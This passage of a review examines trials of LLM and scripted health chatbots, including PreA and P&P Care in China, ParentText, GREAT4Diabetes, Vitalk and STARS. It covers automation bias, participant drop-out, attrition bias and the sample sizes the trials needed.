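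If the planted errors affected only those three cases, the loss on each was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among doctors who read the bad advice, since only about 70% of the doctors consulted the LLM, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Warnings about specific advice may work better than general training. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light color based on the average of three LLMs from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

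The same approach might have helped the Kano workers, who received good and bad suggestions with no signal to distinguish them. But the trial used errors that researchers wrote deliberately, and other LLMs may detect those more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all the models recommend the same unnecessary anemia test, the system will show a green light.

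## Two randomized trials of chatbots used by patients: PreA and P&P Care

AI Consult and the tool in Kano advised health workers, whereas PreA and P&P Care are LLM chatbots that patients use themselves. Two overlapping teams at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences and Peking Union Medical College tested them. PreA questions patients before a hospital visit and writes a report for the specialist they are about to see. P&P Care, named after population medicine and public health, advises people in their communities, with no doctor in the conversation. Both run on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. Both trials met their goals, but neither measured whether anyone's health improved.

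### A report for the specialist

Many Chinese patients skip primary care and go straight to a hospital specialist, who sees them without a referral letter. PreA, short for "pre-assessment", does the work that a primary care doctor would normally do first. The patient or a relative speaks or types to the chatbot on a phone. After about eight to ten exchanges, it writes a report that suggests one to three diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, and recommends tests and treatment. The specialist reads the report on the patient's phone just before the visit. The researchers arranged it this way so that specialists could not paste the text into their notes, as the officers in Nairobi could.

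*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the chatbot PreA at two teaching hospitals in western China, one in Guilin and one in Gansu province. Between February and April 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 2,138 people from the waiting rooms to use PreA alone, to use it with an assistant's help, or not to use it. The analysis covered 2,069 of them, about 690 per group, who saw 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. More than a third had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan (about $280).

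The three main outcomes were consultation length, specialists' ratings of how much the report helped them coordinate care, and patients' ratings of how easy it was to communicate. All ratings ran from 1 to 5, and every difference in the table is statistically significant.

| | PreA alone | No chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation, minutes | 3.14 | 4.41 | −1.27 |
| Care coordination, rated by specialists | 3.69 | 1.73 | +1.96 |
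| Ease of communication, rated by patients | 3.99 | 3.44 | +0.55 |
| Specialist's attentiveness, rated by patients | 3.87 | 3.36 | +0.51 |
| Patients' satisfaction | 3.99 | 3.41 | +0.58 |
| Patients' willingness to have such a visit again | 3.79 | 2.81 | +0.98 |

Patients who had an assistant's help gave similar ratings, and their consultations lasted 3.17 minutes. Tao and colleagues conclude that the chatbot can work without staff. That is reasonable for the people they enrolled, who had to be able to use a mobile phone or have a caregiver who could. Patients who would struggle most with a chatbot may still need help.

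### Shorter visits and better ratings

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA (95% interval 22.7% to 34.8%). This is the most reliable of the main results because it comes from platform and hospital records rather than opinions. Specialists spent 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with 4 seconds on the routine report for other patients. Including reading time reduces the saving to about 24%. Patients spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so their total time in conversation rose by about two minutes, but they would otherwise have spent the chatbot time waiting.

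In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Basu, 2026), the physician Sanjay Basu points out that part of the saving is therefore work moved from doctors to patients. Basu also doubts that shortening a visit of only about four minutes improves it.

The ratings are weaker evidence. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and specialists could recognize a PreA report because the routine report contained only the patient's age and sex. As Basu writes, doctors will almost always find a structured report more useful than that. Tao and colleagues describe the rise in the specialists' rating, from 1.73 to 3.69, as a 113% increase, but the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If it ran from 0 to 4, the same answers would average 0.73 and 2.69, a 268% increase. Basu prefers to give the difference, about two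 points.

The trial cannot show how much of the benefit depends on an LLM, because no group of patients received a paper questionnaire about their symptoms or a few minutes with a nurse instead of the chatbot. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) are planning a review of this problem. In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, they warn that a chatbot can look better than it is if the control group receives much less time and attention.

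Specialists in the trial also saw more patients per shift than matched colleagues outside it (28.5 compared with 24.8), and their patients waited no longer. The researchers did not randomize the specialists, so those who took part may already have been faster. PreA could explain the whole difference only if the patients who used it, about 12 per specialist, all came in a single shift. Saving 1.25 minutes on each would then free about 16 minutes, enough for roughly four more visits.

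### What the specialists did with the diagnoses

The PreA trial measured no health outcomes. Tao and colleagues did not check the diagnoses against a reference standard or count return visits, complications or missed illnesses. The closest they came was an analysis, added after the trial, that compared 576 PreA reports with the specialists' notes on the same patients. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases. In most of the others the specialist had written no diagnosis, and agreement was more than 90% among the cases that could be compared.

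This is weak evidence that PreA diagnoses accurately, because the specialists had read its report before they wrote their notes. The standard was also generous, since a report could count as agreeing if it included an accepted alternative diagnosis. Doctors on the research panel rated PreA's reports much higher than the specialists' notes (4.49 versus 2.49 for diagnosis), but that comparison included the blank notes.

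The researchers also looked for signs that specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. They trained a classifier to distinguish notes on patients who had used PreA from notes on those who had not, and it did little better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes also did not differ clearly between the two groups.

That is reassuring up to a point, but 72 of the 111 specialists said PreA was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features. If the suggestions had changed many decisions, there should have been some sign of it in the notes. Perhaps the suggestions mostly confirmed what the specialists would have concluded anyway, or perhaps the comparison was too coarse to detect the changes. Basu argues that researchers should record directly when doctors accept, modify or reject a suggestion,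 and wants future trials to count how often the chatbot leaves out an important finding or invents one. Visit length and patient satisfaction might not reveal such errors, because a specialist who trusts a report that omits chest pain could finish the visit sooner and leave the patient satisfied.

### Why local consultations made the model worse

Before the trial, the team recorded 515 consultations in rural clinics and urban health centers in 11 provinces, 78% of them in low-income regions. To adapt PreA to local patients, they fine-tuned a copy on the transcripts. The original and the tuned copy each interviewed 300 patients simulated by software. A panel scored the resulting reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had written them.

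| | Original PreA | PreA tuned on local consultations |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The tuned copy gave no diagnosis for 90 of the 300 patients (30.0%) and suggested no tests for 118 patients who needed them (39.3%). It also skipped questions that guidelines recommend, sometimes failed to establish the patient's age and sex, and copied the doctors' unfriendly tone.

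Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce what the recorded doctors said, right or wrong. Their average consultation times ranged from 1.5 to 4 minutes, and a doctor with so little time leaves out questions. *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset* reports that a community health worker had warned the team about training on old conversations: "you will just teach it our old problems."

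Transcripts also omit whatever a doctor did without speaking, and the researchers had to deal with passages that referred only implicitly to a physical examination. A doctor who has pressed on a sore abdomen may choose a treatment without saying the diagnosis aloud. A model trained on transcripts alone would learn to leave out the diagnosis too, even though it has not examined the patient. This probably explains some of the missing diagnoses, though the researchers did not test this.

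The technical setup made the problem worse. PreA's strengths, such as asking thorough questions and offering a diagnosis, came largely from its prompts. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and Tao and colleagues explain that when the prompts conflicted with patterns in the training data, the model tended to follow those patterns.

The team presents the result as evidence for codesign, in which future users help to design a product. Patients, caregivers, health workers and doctors helped shape PreA's prompts. But the simulation included no version built without codesign, so it shows that training on raw local data made PreA worse, but not whether codesign helped. The team had also refined PreA with simulated patients of the same kind, which may have favored the original version. Basu treats the simulation as a source of hypotheses and adds that it is evidence against careless training on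 raw dialogues, but not against all use of local data. HelpMum's results in Nigeria are consistent with this, since its maternal health model improved after training on examples that clinicians had partly prepared.

### Designing P&P Care with its users

Codesign played a larger part in P&P Care, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*. In autumn 2024 they met 12 patients, 8 caregivers and 16 community health workers in Beijing, who tried three existing Chinese health chatbots and explained what was wrong with them. Researchers then acted as patients with little health knowledge, while community members acted as designers and decided what a good conversation should be like. The community members wanted the chatbot to be concise and to keep to the length the patient expected, and both became criteria for scoring it.

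*Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them* describes an older woman whose main fear was that she would not know how to begin. The team made videos of up to 30 seconds each on how to start and end a conversation, manage the time and choose the topics. In a first pilot, 12 of 20 patients preferred speaking to typing, so engineers added live speech recognition.

Internet problems emerged in a second pilot in the rural mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, where only 4 of 10 patients completed a consultation. The engineers shortened replies on slow connections, stored some functions on the phone, allowed more time before a connection timed out, and prioritized text. In the later trial, only 31 of 2,202 participants quit because of network problems.

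These repairs are the best evidence for codesign in either project, because each fixed a fault that users found and a test on written cases would have missed. The trial did not compare P&P Care with a chatbot built any other way.

### A trial in which everyone used the chatbot

In March 2025 the team randomly assigned 2,202 people in urban and rural communities across 11 Chinese provinces. The analysis included 2,113 of them. Their average age was 44.5, and 59% lived in rural areas. All of them used P&P Care, but 1,060 could watch the videos first, while the other 1,053 prepared for the consultation without them. The trial therefore tested whether the videos helped people use the chatbot, not whether the chatbot was better than ordinary care. Li and colleagues could not include an ordinary-care group because there were too few primary care doctors and those available were reluctant to be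 recorded.

The main outcome was "objective awareness of health needs", which the researchers intended to measure how actively a person could manage their health through the chatbot. An assessor who did not know the person's group scored each conversation. The video group averaged 2.95 out of 5 and the others 2.34, a difference of 0.61 points (P < 0.001). The video group's conversations also scored 0.26 to 0.45 points higher on five other qualities, such as completeness and empathy.

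An earlier test with simulated patients had predicted a gain of 1.25 points, twice as large. Li and colleagues had expected the simulation to exaggerate the gain somewhat, and after checking the first 500 participants they raised the planned sample from 1,200 to 2,000. In Britain, Bean and colleagues also found that simulated users poorly predicted how real people would do with a chatbot.

The videos helped people aged 40 and over more than younger people (0.76 points compared with 0.38). They helped rural participants less than urban ones (0.53 compared with 0.73), although rural communities usually have fewer doctors. Rural participants may have watched less of the videos, but the researchers could not check this.

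The videos taught people how to open and steer a conversation with a chatbot, and assessors then scored that conversation, so the outcome was close to what the videos taught. The group with the videos also had longer conversations (1,496 words on average, compared with 1,222), which gave the assessors more to credit. A higher score does not establish that people understood their illnesses better.

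Participants' own ratings of their awareness were nearly the same in both groups, 3.79 with the videos and 3.72 without them (P = 0.12). The videos narrowed the gap between these ratings and the assessors' scores from 1.37 points to 0.83, but only because the assessors' scores rose. Li and colleagues emphasize the narrower gap and suggest that the videos may help people judge their knowledge more accurately, but it adds nothing to the main result.

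Participants completed a questionnaire after the consultation, but nobody contacted them later to ask whether they had seen a doctor, followed the advice or recovered. A single session also cannot show whether people would keep using the chatbot, and drop-out is a common problem with messaging chatbots.

### Comparing the chatbot with doctors

Li and colleagues tried to make up for the missing control group by collecting 110 recorded consultations from clinics and 110 from HaoDF, a Chinese telemedicine site. Doctors scored the chatbot's diagnoses at 4.13 when patients had the videos, compared with 2.86 for the clinics and 2.30 for HaoDF. The chatbot's choice of tests also scored higher, by a similar margin.

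This comparison was not randomized, and the patients may have differed. The clinic doctors had agreed to be recorded, so they may have been better than average, which would make the chatbot's lead more impressive. Other features favored the chatbot. Its conversations averaged about 1,360 words, compared with about 260 in the clinics, and longer answers tend to score better for completeness. Clinic doctors also physically examined the patient in 39% of consultations, which the chatbot cannot do, and a transcript captures little of what they learned.

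The researchers also report that every reply in the trial was safe and free of hallucinations. This is hard to reconcile with the Nairobi safety study, in which doctors found hallucinations in 3.4% of replies from the larger GPT-4o. P&P Care rewrites replies that fail automatic checks, which should remove some errors. But its hallucination check detects contradictions between the model's own answers, so it could miss a false statement the model makes consistently.

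### What each trial counts as success

| | PreA | P&P Care |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | A chatbot before a specialist visit | Short videos before a chatbot consultation |
| Compared with | No chatbot | The same chatbot without the videos |
| People analyzed | 2,069 | 2,113 |
| Main measures | Length of visit, specialists' and patients' ratings | Assessors' score of the conversation |
| Last contact | Questionnaire after the visit | Questionnaire after the consultation |
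| Health outcomes | None | None |

PreA saved specialists' time and left both specialists and patients happier with the visit. P&P Care improved conversations with a chatbot, which is a much narrower outcome. However, its two groups were more alike than PreA's, so its result is easier to attribute to the videos.

Who judges success can also matter. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) covers 802 adults in the United States who used a chatbot to prepare for appointments. A chatbot designed for this purpose beat a plain one built on the same LLM, both in clinicians' blinded evaluations and in patients' own reports. Yet the clinicians' and patients' scores were not significantly correlated, so clinicians did not reliably give high ratings to the conversations that patients liked. P&P Care's main result comes from assessors, while two of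 PreA's three main results come from the people who took part in the visit.

Basu considers the PreA trial one of the more rigorous of its kind and recommends using such tools under supervision to help hand patients over to specialists, not to diagnose independently. Basu worries most about fairness, because clinics with the fewest doctors have the most reason to let a chatbot take over, and poor patients could end up talking mainly to software while richer ones keep their time with a doctor. PreA's developers received technical support from the Chinese company Tencent and are discussing commercial licenses, and Basu notes that closed products are harder for outsiders to evaluate.

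P&P Care has attracted less outside comment than PreA. Basu mentions it only as a companion trial and as a reason to test codesign further. Li and colleagues call for trials against ordinary care and for long-term studies of health. In *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, they go further and describe participants who gained confidence in understanding and managing their own health. The trial gives little support for this, since the videos did not clearly change how well people thought they understood their health, and nobody checked how they managed it afterwards.

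## Messaging chatbots for self-care and mental health

PreA and P&P Care use an LLM to write their replies, but most chatbots that health programs have offered by phone in poorer countries are scripted, with every message written in advance. These scripted chatbots teach parenting, diabetes care or ways of coping with low mood over days or weeks, so they depend on people coming back, but most people soon stop using them.

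### How quickly parents left ParentText

ParentText is a scripted chatbot designed to prevent child abuse by teaching parents to praise their children, spend time with them and manage stress. UNICEF and local partners enrolled parents in Jamaica, Malaysia and the Philippines between August 2021 and January 2022. The chatbot sent three messages a day for 38 days, mainly through WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. In *Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, Klapow, Zinser and colleagues (2026) analyzed the records of all 1,293 parents who enrolled, 1,114 of them in Jamaica.

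The researchers do not report how many parents the partners invited, so the funnel below starts with 1,000 parents who enrolled. The funnel would be steeper if it included parents who ignored the invitation. The last column combines the three countries and mostly reflects Jamaica.

| Of every 1,000 parents who enrolled | Jamaica | Malaysia | Philippines | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the sign-up steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 947 | 997 |
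| Still active on day 3 | 490 | 679 | 373 | 495 |
| Still active on day 7 | 189 | 513 | 133 | 207 |
| Still active on day 14 | 78 | 397 | 40 | 97 |
| Still active on day 30 | 12 | 77 | 13 | 16 |

The median parent using ParentText stayed for two days and finished one of about 20 modules. Klapow and colleagues propose judging such programs by "effective access", meaning whether people stay long enough to receive more than a token amount of the program. If finishing at least a quarter of the content counts as effective access, about 80 of ParentText's 1,293 parents (6.2%) had it.

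The table probably overstates the loss somewhat. Its percentages fit groups of 78 parents in Malaysia and 75 in the Philippines, not the 82 and 97 who enrolled. The parents missing from it are probably among the 127 across all three countries who last wrote to the chatbot after day 38, whom the researchers left out of their main analysis. If all 127 had stayed throughout, 285 of every 1,000 parents would have been active on day 7 and 113 on day 30. Some of them probably came back only once after a long gap, but even with the higher figures, most parents left within a week.

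Far more parents stayed in the program in Malaysia than in the other two countries. The Malaysian participants were employees and former clients of the government family agency that ran the program, and the agency's trainers recruited them. Employees may have felt obliged to continue. In the Philippines, the partners recruited low-income families who received cash benefits.

### Why parents left, and the redesign

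In interviews, parents said the ParentText chatbot was hard to return to. It moved on to new material every day, whether or not they had finished the last lesson, and it timed out after 15 to 20 minutes. A Filipino parent who replied late because of cooking got a message saying that the chatbot did not understand, and another had to type words exactly as the program expected, including apostrophes. WhatsApp and Messenger also restrict the automated messages that can be sent to people who have not replied. ParentText could send only one unprompted message in 24 hours, so a parent who missed it might never receive another.

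A panel of six people with experience of such programs proposed 29 changes and rated 20 of them highly feasible. The new version would send one message a day instead of three and split the 38 days into series of two to four days, each with its own goal. Parents would move at their own pace and choose when messages arrive. Reminders would use templates that the messaging companies approve in advance and exempt from the limit.

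Klapow and colleagues conclude from this that developers should test whether people can resume after hours or days away, make messages less burdensome without cutting the content, and treat bringing people back as a core feature. These principles are sensible, but the evidence on why parents left is thin. The interviews covered 18 parents in Malaysia and the Philippines and one program organizer in Jamaica. In Malaysia, only 9 of the 26 parents contacted took part, and officers of the agency that ran the program interviewed them. Parents who found the chatbot useless were probably less likely to agree to an interview, or to say so in one. The conclusion that most parents left because of practical barriers rather than lack of interest is therefore uncertain.

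The researchers also lacked the data to test whether poorer parents or those with weaker digital skills left sooner. They found that the odds of leaving within a week were 2.24 times as high for parents of children aged 2 to 9 as for parents of babies.

Use was also low in ParentText's first pilot in South Africa, where only 20 to 27 of 96 participants opened the material on each of four topics, according to *Exploring the Association Between Behavioral Determinants and Intention to Use*. Trials in South Africa and Malaysia have since tested some of the proposed changes. An LLM could handle a missing apostrophe, but it would be subject to the same limit on unanswered messages.

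### Diabetes lessons in Cape Town

GREAT4Diabetes, a WhatsApp chatbot for people with type 2 diabetes in Cape Town, had a similar loss of users. It plays 16 recorded voice messages of three to four minutes each, in English, Afrikaans or Xhosa. *Evaluating the Implementation of the GREAT4Diabetes WhatsApp Chatbot* (Mash, Schouw and Fischer, 2022) reports that 8,158 people opened the chat in 2021, when the pandemic had stopped most group teaching at clinics. Of these, 4,577 (56%) agreed to the terms and received the first message, and 575 (7%) received the last.

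The program may have lost listeners because of the order of its lessons. The first two were about COVID-19, and 45% of those who began dropped out before the third, "What is diabetes?". Advice on food did not come until the fourth lesson, although people with diabetes in an earlier South African study had asked for lessons on diet and exercise.

Completion rates also varied with how people heard about the chatbot. A national television report brought in over 6,000 people in a day and overloaded the system, but only 4.5% of viewers who joined finished the course, compared with 16.5% of the 170 people health workers recruited. Television still produced ten times as many finishers, 280 compared with 28, because it reached far more people.

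Running the chatbot for six months cost $30,607, or $6.69 for each person who began. The cost for each person who received the last message was about $53, or about $83 including the cost of building the chatbot. Many of those who left early may still have learned something, so the cost per person who benefited is somewhere in between.

Mash and colleagues did not measure blood sugar, so the health benefits are unknown. Of the 494 people who answered at the end, 351 said they had changed their behavior "a lot", but those 351 are only 8% of the people who began. More than 90% of listeners rated each message useful, but most people who disliked the messages had stopped listening. Mash and colleagues call for a clinical trial.

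### Two trials from 2021

Researchers in Malawi and South Africa randomized people to scripted chatbots in 2021, before LLM chatbots became common. Both trials found benefits but lost most of their participants.

Kleinau, Lamba and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot in improving the mental wellbeing of health workers*, tested the Vitalk app in Malawi, which had about one psychiatrist for every 10 million people. Vitalk offers daily conversations and exercises based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Psychologists wrote the conversations, and the version used in Malawi could not interpret free text, although the paper describes such chatbots as driven by artificial intelligence.

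The researchers randomly assigned health workers, mostly nurses, to use Vitalk for eight weeks or to receive links to four mental health websites. They give the number randomized as 1,584 in one place and 1,493 in another. In the chatbot group, 215 people (29%) completed the anxiety questionnaire at both the start and the end, compared with 296 (40%) in the website group. The chatbot group lost more participants partly because people had trouble installing the app and signing in.

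Among participants who stayed in the study, depression scores fell by 0.68 points more with Vitalk than with the websites, on a scale from 0 to 27 (95% interval 0.21 to 1.15). Anxiety scores fell by 0.44 points more, on a scale from 0 to 21, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. The improvement in burnout was not significant either. Resilience scores rose by 1.47 points more, on a scale from 14 to 98.

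Vitalk had a small effect relative to the website, about 0.16 standard deviations (the typical spread of scores between people) for depression and 0.12 for anxiety. Kleinau and colleagues describe the effect as medium, but that figure is based on comparing the same people before and after, which is less fair because the website group improved too. Most participants had few symptoms to begin with, which left little room to improve, and the trial excluded those at the highest risk.

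The South African trial, reported in *Effects of digital chatbot on gender attitudes* (De Filippo, Bellatin and colleagues, 2023), was much larger. The researchers recruited 19,643 women aged 18 to 24 through Facebook in 31 days and assigned them to four groups. One group received only quizzes. Each of the others used a different scripted WhatsApp chatbot: an information service about sex and relationships, a game called ChattyCuz that gave feedback on the user's answers, or a drama told in recorded voice notes. The researchers measured attitudes to gender equality within four days, and violence or abuse by a partner after three months.

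| | Quizzes only | Information | Game | Drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women assigned | 3,930 | 3,929 | 5,891 | 5,893 |
| Answered the attitudes quiz | 3,867 (98%) | 928 (24%) | 3,517 (60%) | 3,318 (56%) |
| Answered after three months | 1,474 (38%) | 366 (9%) | 1,127 (19%) | 1,043 (18%) |
| Effect on attitudes, in standard deviations | – | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The paper's three-month retention figures look more even, at 31% to 39% in every group, because they count only women who had already answered the attitudes quiz. The share of all assigned women who stayed was twice as high in the quiz group as in the game or drama group.

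About 55% of the women who played the game reported abuse by a partner in the past month, compared with 62% in the quiz group. After adjustment, the difference was 7 percentage points. The paper gives a 95% interval of 5 to 9 points, which looks too narrow because the reported standard error of about 2 points implies a range of about 3 to 11. The drama had no clear effect on abuse.

The researchers defined abuse broadly. For example, one question asked whether the woman feared that her boyfriend would share an intimate photo. Most of the reduction came from psychological and online abuse. Physical and sexual violence fell by only 2 points, which could be due to chance. Women who had just learned to recognize controlling behavior might have reported more of it, which would tend to hide a benefit.

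### What happens when a trial counts only those who stay

Randomization makes groups alike at the start, but if people leave for reasons related to their health, the remaining groups may differ even if the chatbot has no effect. The trial in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* shows this pattern. By the one-month follow-up, 51 of its 285 participants had left, more of them from the chatbot group than from the control group. Those who left had started with more anxiety and more depression than those who stayed (depression scores of 9.6 compared with 7.0 on the scale used in Malawi).

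The Malawian study compared each person's change over time, which removes the simplest form of this error but not the bias that arises when people who feel no better drop out. Suppose half of the health workers would improve by 2 points and half not at all, whichever tool they received. The average gain would be 1 point in both groups if everyone stayed. Now suppose the website group keeps 40 of every 100 people, half of them improvers, and the chatbot group keeps 29, of whom 20 are improvers. The website group's average gain is still 1 point, but the chatbot group's becomes 40 ÷ 29, or 1.38 points. A chatbot with no effect would therefore appear to help by about 0.4 points, which is more than half of the effect on depression in Malawi and nearly all of the effect on anxiety.

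The remaining groups appear to have differed. In Malawi, the chatbot group's depression scores started worse than the website group's (4.29 compared with 3.67) and ended slightly better (2.72 compared with 2.99). The difference at the end was not statistically significant, so the measured benefit depends heavily on the gap at the start. Some of that gap may have closed anyway, because people who score unusually badly on one day tend to score closer to average later.

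The same problem could explain the South African result on abuse. If as many women had stayed with the game as with the quizzes, another 1,082 would have answered after three months. The benefit would disappear if 69% of them had reported abuse. That is well above the 55% among the women who stayed, but it is possible if women with controlling partners found it harder to keep using the chatbot. The researchers did not ask about abuse at the start, so nobody can check whether this happened.

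De Filippo and colleagues adjusted for measured differences, such as age and earlier attitudes, and ran further checks. They acknowledge that their main analysis assumes data are "missing at random", meaning that women who left would have answered like women with the same measured characteristics who stayed.

Another chatbot covering the same subject also had a drop-out problem. *A Digital Parenting Intervention With Intimate Partner Violence Prevention Content* describes a small pilot that added lessons on partner violence to ParentText. In South Africa, only one of 20 women and none of the 20 men completed all five lessons. In Jamaica, users' first and last messages were 27 days apart on average, but users wrote on only about five of those days, so this interval can greatly overstate actual use.

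### Scripted chatbots with human support

Newer projects combine scripted chatbots with human support. The World Health Organization's STARS chatbot uses a decision tree to deliver ten lessons on managing stress and solving problems. Trained helpers who are not mental health specialists also phone users for 15 minutes a week over five weeks. Bryant, de Graaff and colleagues (2026), in *A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents*, tested STARS in Jordan with 344 distressed people aged 18 to 21. The control group received basic information about stress.

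After three months, anxiety had improved by 0.70 standard deviations more with STARS than with information alone, and depression by 0.61 more. These effects are about four to six times those in Malawi, although the participants also started with more distress. According to *Effectiveness of a self-help chatbot for conflict-affected youth*, published by the trial's funder, Elrha, users finished 7 of the 10 lessons on average and answered 4 of the 5 calls. The trial tested only the whole package, so it cannot show how much the chatbot added to the calls. The WHO is running another trial in Lithuania and may release STARS if the results are also good.

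The WHO team chose not to use an LLM because a fixed script keeps the advice predictable and clinically safe, according to *System-Level Tensions in Scaling Digital Mental Health*. Scripted chatbots may be less effective, though. In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials among young people, chatbots that generate text or retrieve answers had larger effects than scripted ones. However, none of those trials focused on low-resource settings, and the review compared results across studies of different people, so something other than the technology may explain the difference.

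PracticePal, a scripted chatbot on Telegram, supports face-to-face counseling for depression in rural Madhya Pradesh, India. Community health workers called ASHAs visited patients at home for six sessions and helped them plan activities that might lift their mood. Between visits, the chatbot reminded patients of these plans, recorded their mood and showed short videos. The ASHAs received a weekly summary of what each patient had done.

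Agrawal, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *A Conversational Agent (PracticePal)*, report that 28 of 30 patients were still using the chatbot after the fifth session. Patients used it about 53 times each on average, 85% of the time without a recent reminder. Their average depression score fell from 13.2 to 3.8, but this is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because the study had no control group, the counseling program had already worked in earlier trials, and depression often eases with time. The retention is more informative, though the ASHAs had selected all 30 participants on their visits, and all 30 completed the counseling.

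The chatbot also helped the ASHAs. Some said they had worried about giving wrong advice and that the videos explained points they found difficult. Others said relatives objected to counseling visits because the visits implied the patient was "crazy", but did not mind the patient using a phone.

### Phones, data and literacy

The retention figures exclude people who could not join. Health workers in Malawi needed an Android smartphone, some English and at least two years of college to use Vitalk. Recruitment through Facebook in South Africa missed young women without a private phone or a Facebook account, and De Filippo and colleagues note that these women may include those most at risk of violence.

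Data costs can also cause people with phones to drop out. The Cape Town course used 94 megabytes. Of the 206 people who gave feedback when they asked to stop, 95 blamed data problems and 87 gave no specific reason. Those 206 were a small minority of all who left, and people who run out of data may be the least likely to send a message explaining why. Health workers thought most patients could afford data, and clinics offered free Wi-Fi, but some older patients had basic phones that could not run WhatsApp. A few community health workers played the messages on their own phones during home visits.

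Kleinau and colleagues gave each participant three data packages worth $10 each so that the cost of data would not be a barrier. This made the comparison between the groups fair, but a health ministry that offers Vitalk without free data should expect less use. Even with free data, 45% of the chatbot users who answered a survey on why they had not used it more said they lacked time.

Recorded speech and video can help people who read poorly. Patients in Madhya Pradesh asked for more video in PracticePal for this reason, although slow connections made the existing videos hard to load. ParentText's panel also thought video and audio were important for parents with weak literacy, but rated audio and video improvements as the least feasible changes.

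In the Indian pilot, the researchers lent every patient a smartphone, partly because many households had only one. Women used the chatbot 62 times on average and men 42, a difference that could be due to chance. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that women relied more on the borrowed phone because fewer of them had their own. If so, a program that asks people to use their own phones would lose some of its most active users. The researchers plan to test PracticePal on patients' own phones next.

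## How the trial designs have been criticised

The trials of scripted chatbots lost many of their participants. The LLM studies kept most of theirs, but their size, measures, judges and funding are all open to criticism. Some of the criticisms come from outsiders and some from the researchers themselves, while others follow from the published figures. All the tools in this table run on LLMs:

| Study | User | Compared with | Who judged | Main outcome | Result |
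|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutunda and colleagues, Rwanda | None (LLMs answered health workers' questions) | Doctors and nurses answering the same questions | Six senior doctors | Scores for answers | LLMs scored higher |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Pakistan | Doctors trained to use LLMs | Trained doctors without an LLM | Graders who did not know the group | Scores on written cases | 71% with GPT-4o, 43% without |
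| *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, Kenya | None (LLMs answered written cases) | Clinicians answering the same cases | Panels of doctors | Ratings of answers | LLMs scored higher on most criteria |
| Si and colleagues, China | Simulated patients | Primary care doctors | Researchers using Chinese guidelines | Correct diagnosis | 77% with ERNIE Bot, 25% with doctors |
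| Korom and colleagues, Nairobi | Clinicians at Penda | Clinicians without the tool | 108 doctors reading notes | Errors in care | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Agweyu and colleagues, safety study | Clinicians at Penda | No comparison group | 30 doctors reading notes | Harmful advice | In 7.8% of visits |
| Agweyu and colleagues, randomized trial | 103 clinical officers at Penda | Officers without the tool | Six family physicians | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without, no clear difference |
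| Abaluck and colleagues, Kano | 21 community health extension workers | The same worker's plan before the advice | Physicians who had examined the patient | Errors in the plan | 0.9 points fewer, no clear difference |
| Tao and colleagues, China | Hospital patients | No chatbot | Specialists, patients and hospital records | Length of visit, ratings | 29% shorter, higher ratings |
| Li and colleagues, China | Members of the public | The same chatbot without training videos | Assessors reading conversations | Score for the conversation | 0.61 points higher out of 5 |

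Only the randomized trial of AI Consult had patients' health as its main outcome, so it has drawn most of the criticism about size and measurement.

### Too few patients to detect a modest benefit

Agweyu and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

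*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 patients per group.

That number is valid only if patients' results are independent. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so the researchers multiplied it by 1.5, a correction known as the design effect, to get about 3,500. They then raised it to 3,900 per group to allow for losing 10% of patients. The trial met its target of 9,000 patients in total, which left some margin.

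The weak point is the assumption that the tool would halve treatment failure. A smaller benefit requires far more patients, because the formula squares the difference between the two rates:

| Failure rate with the tool (2% without it) | Relative reduction | Patients per group, from the formula | After allowing for clustering and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 50% | 2,300 | 3,900 |
| 1.5% | 25% | 10,800 | 18,000 |
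| 1.68% | 16% | 27,700 | 46,000 |

If the tool prevented a quarter of failures, a trial with 9,347 patients would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting that effect.

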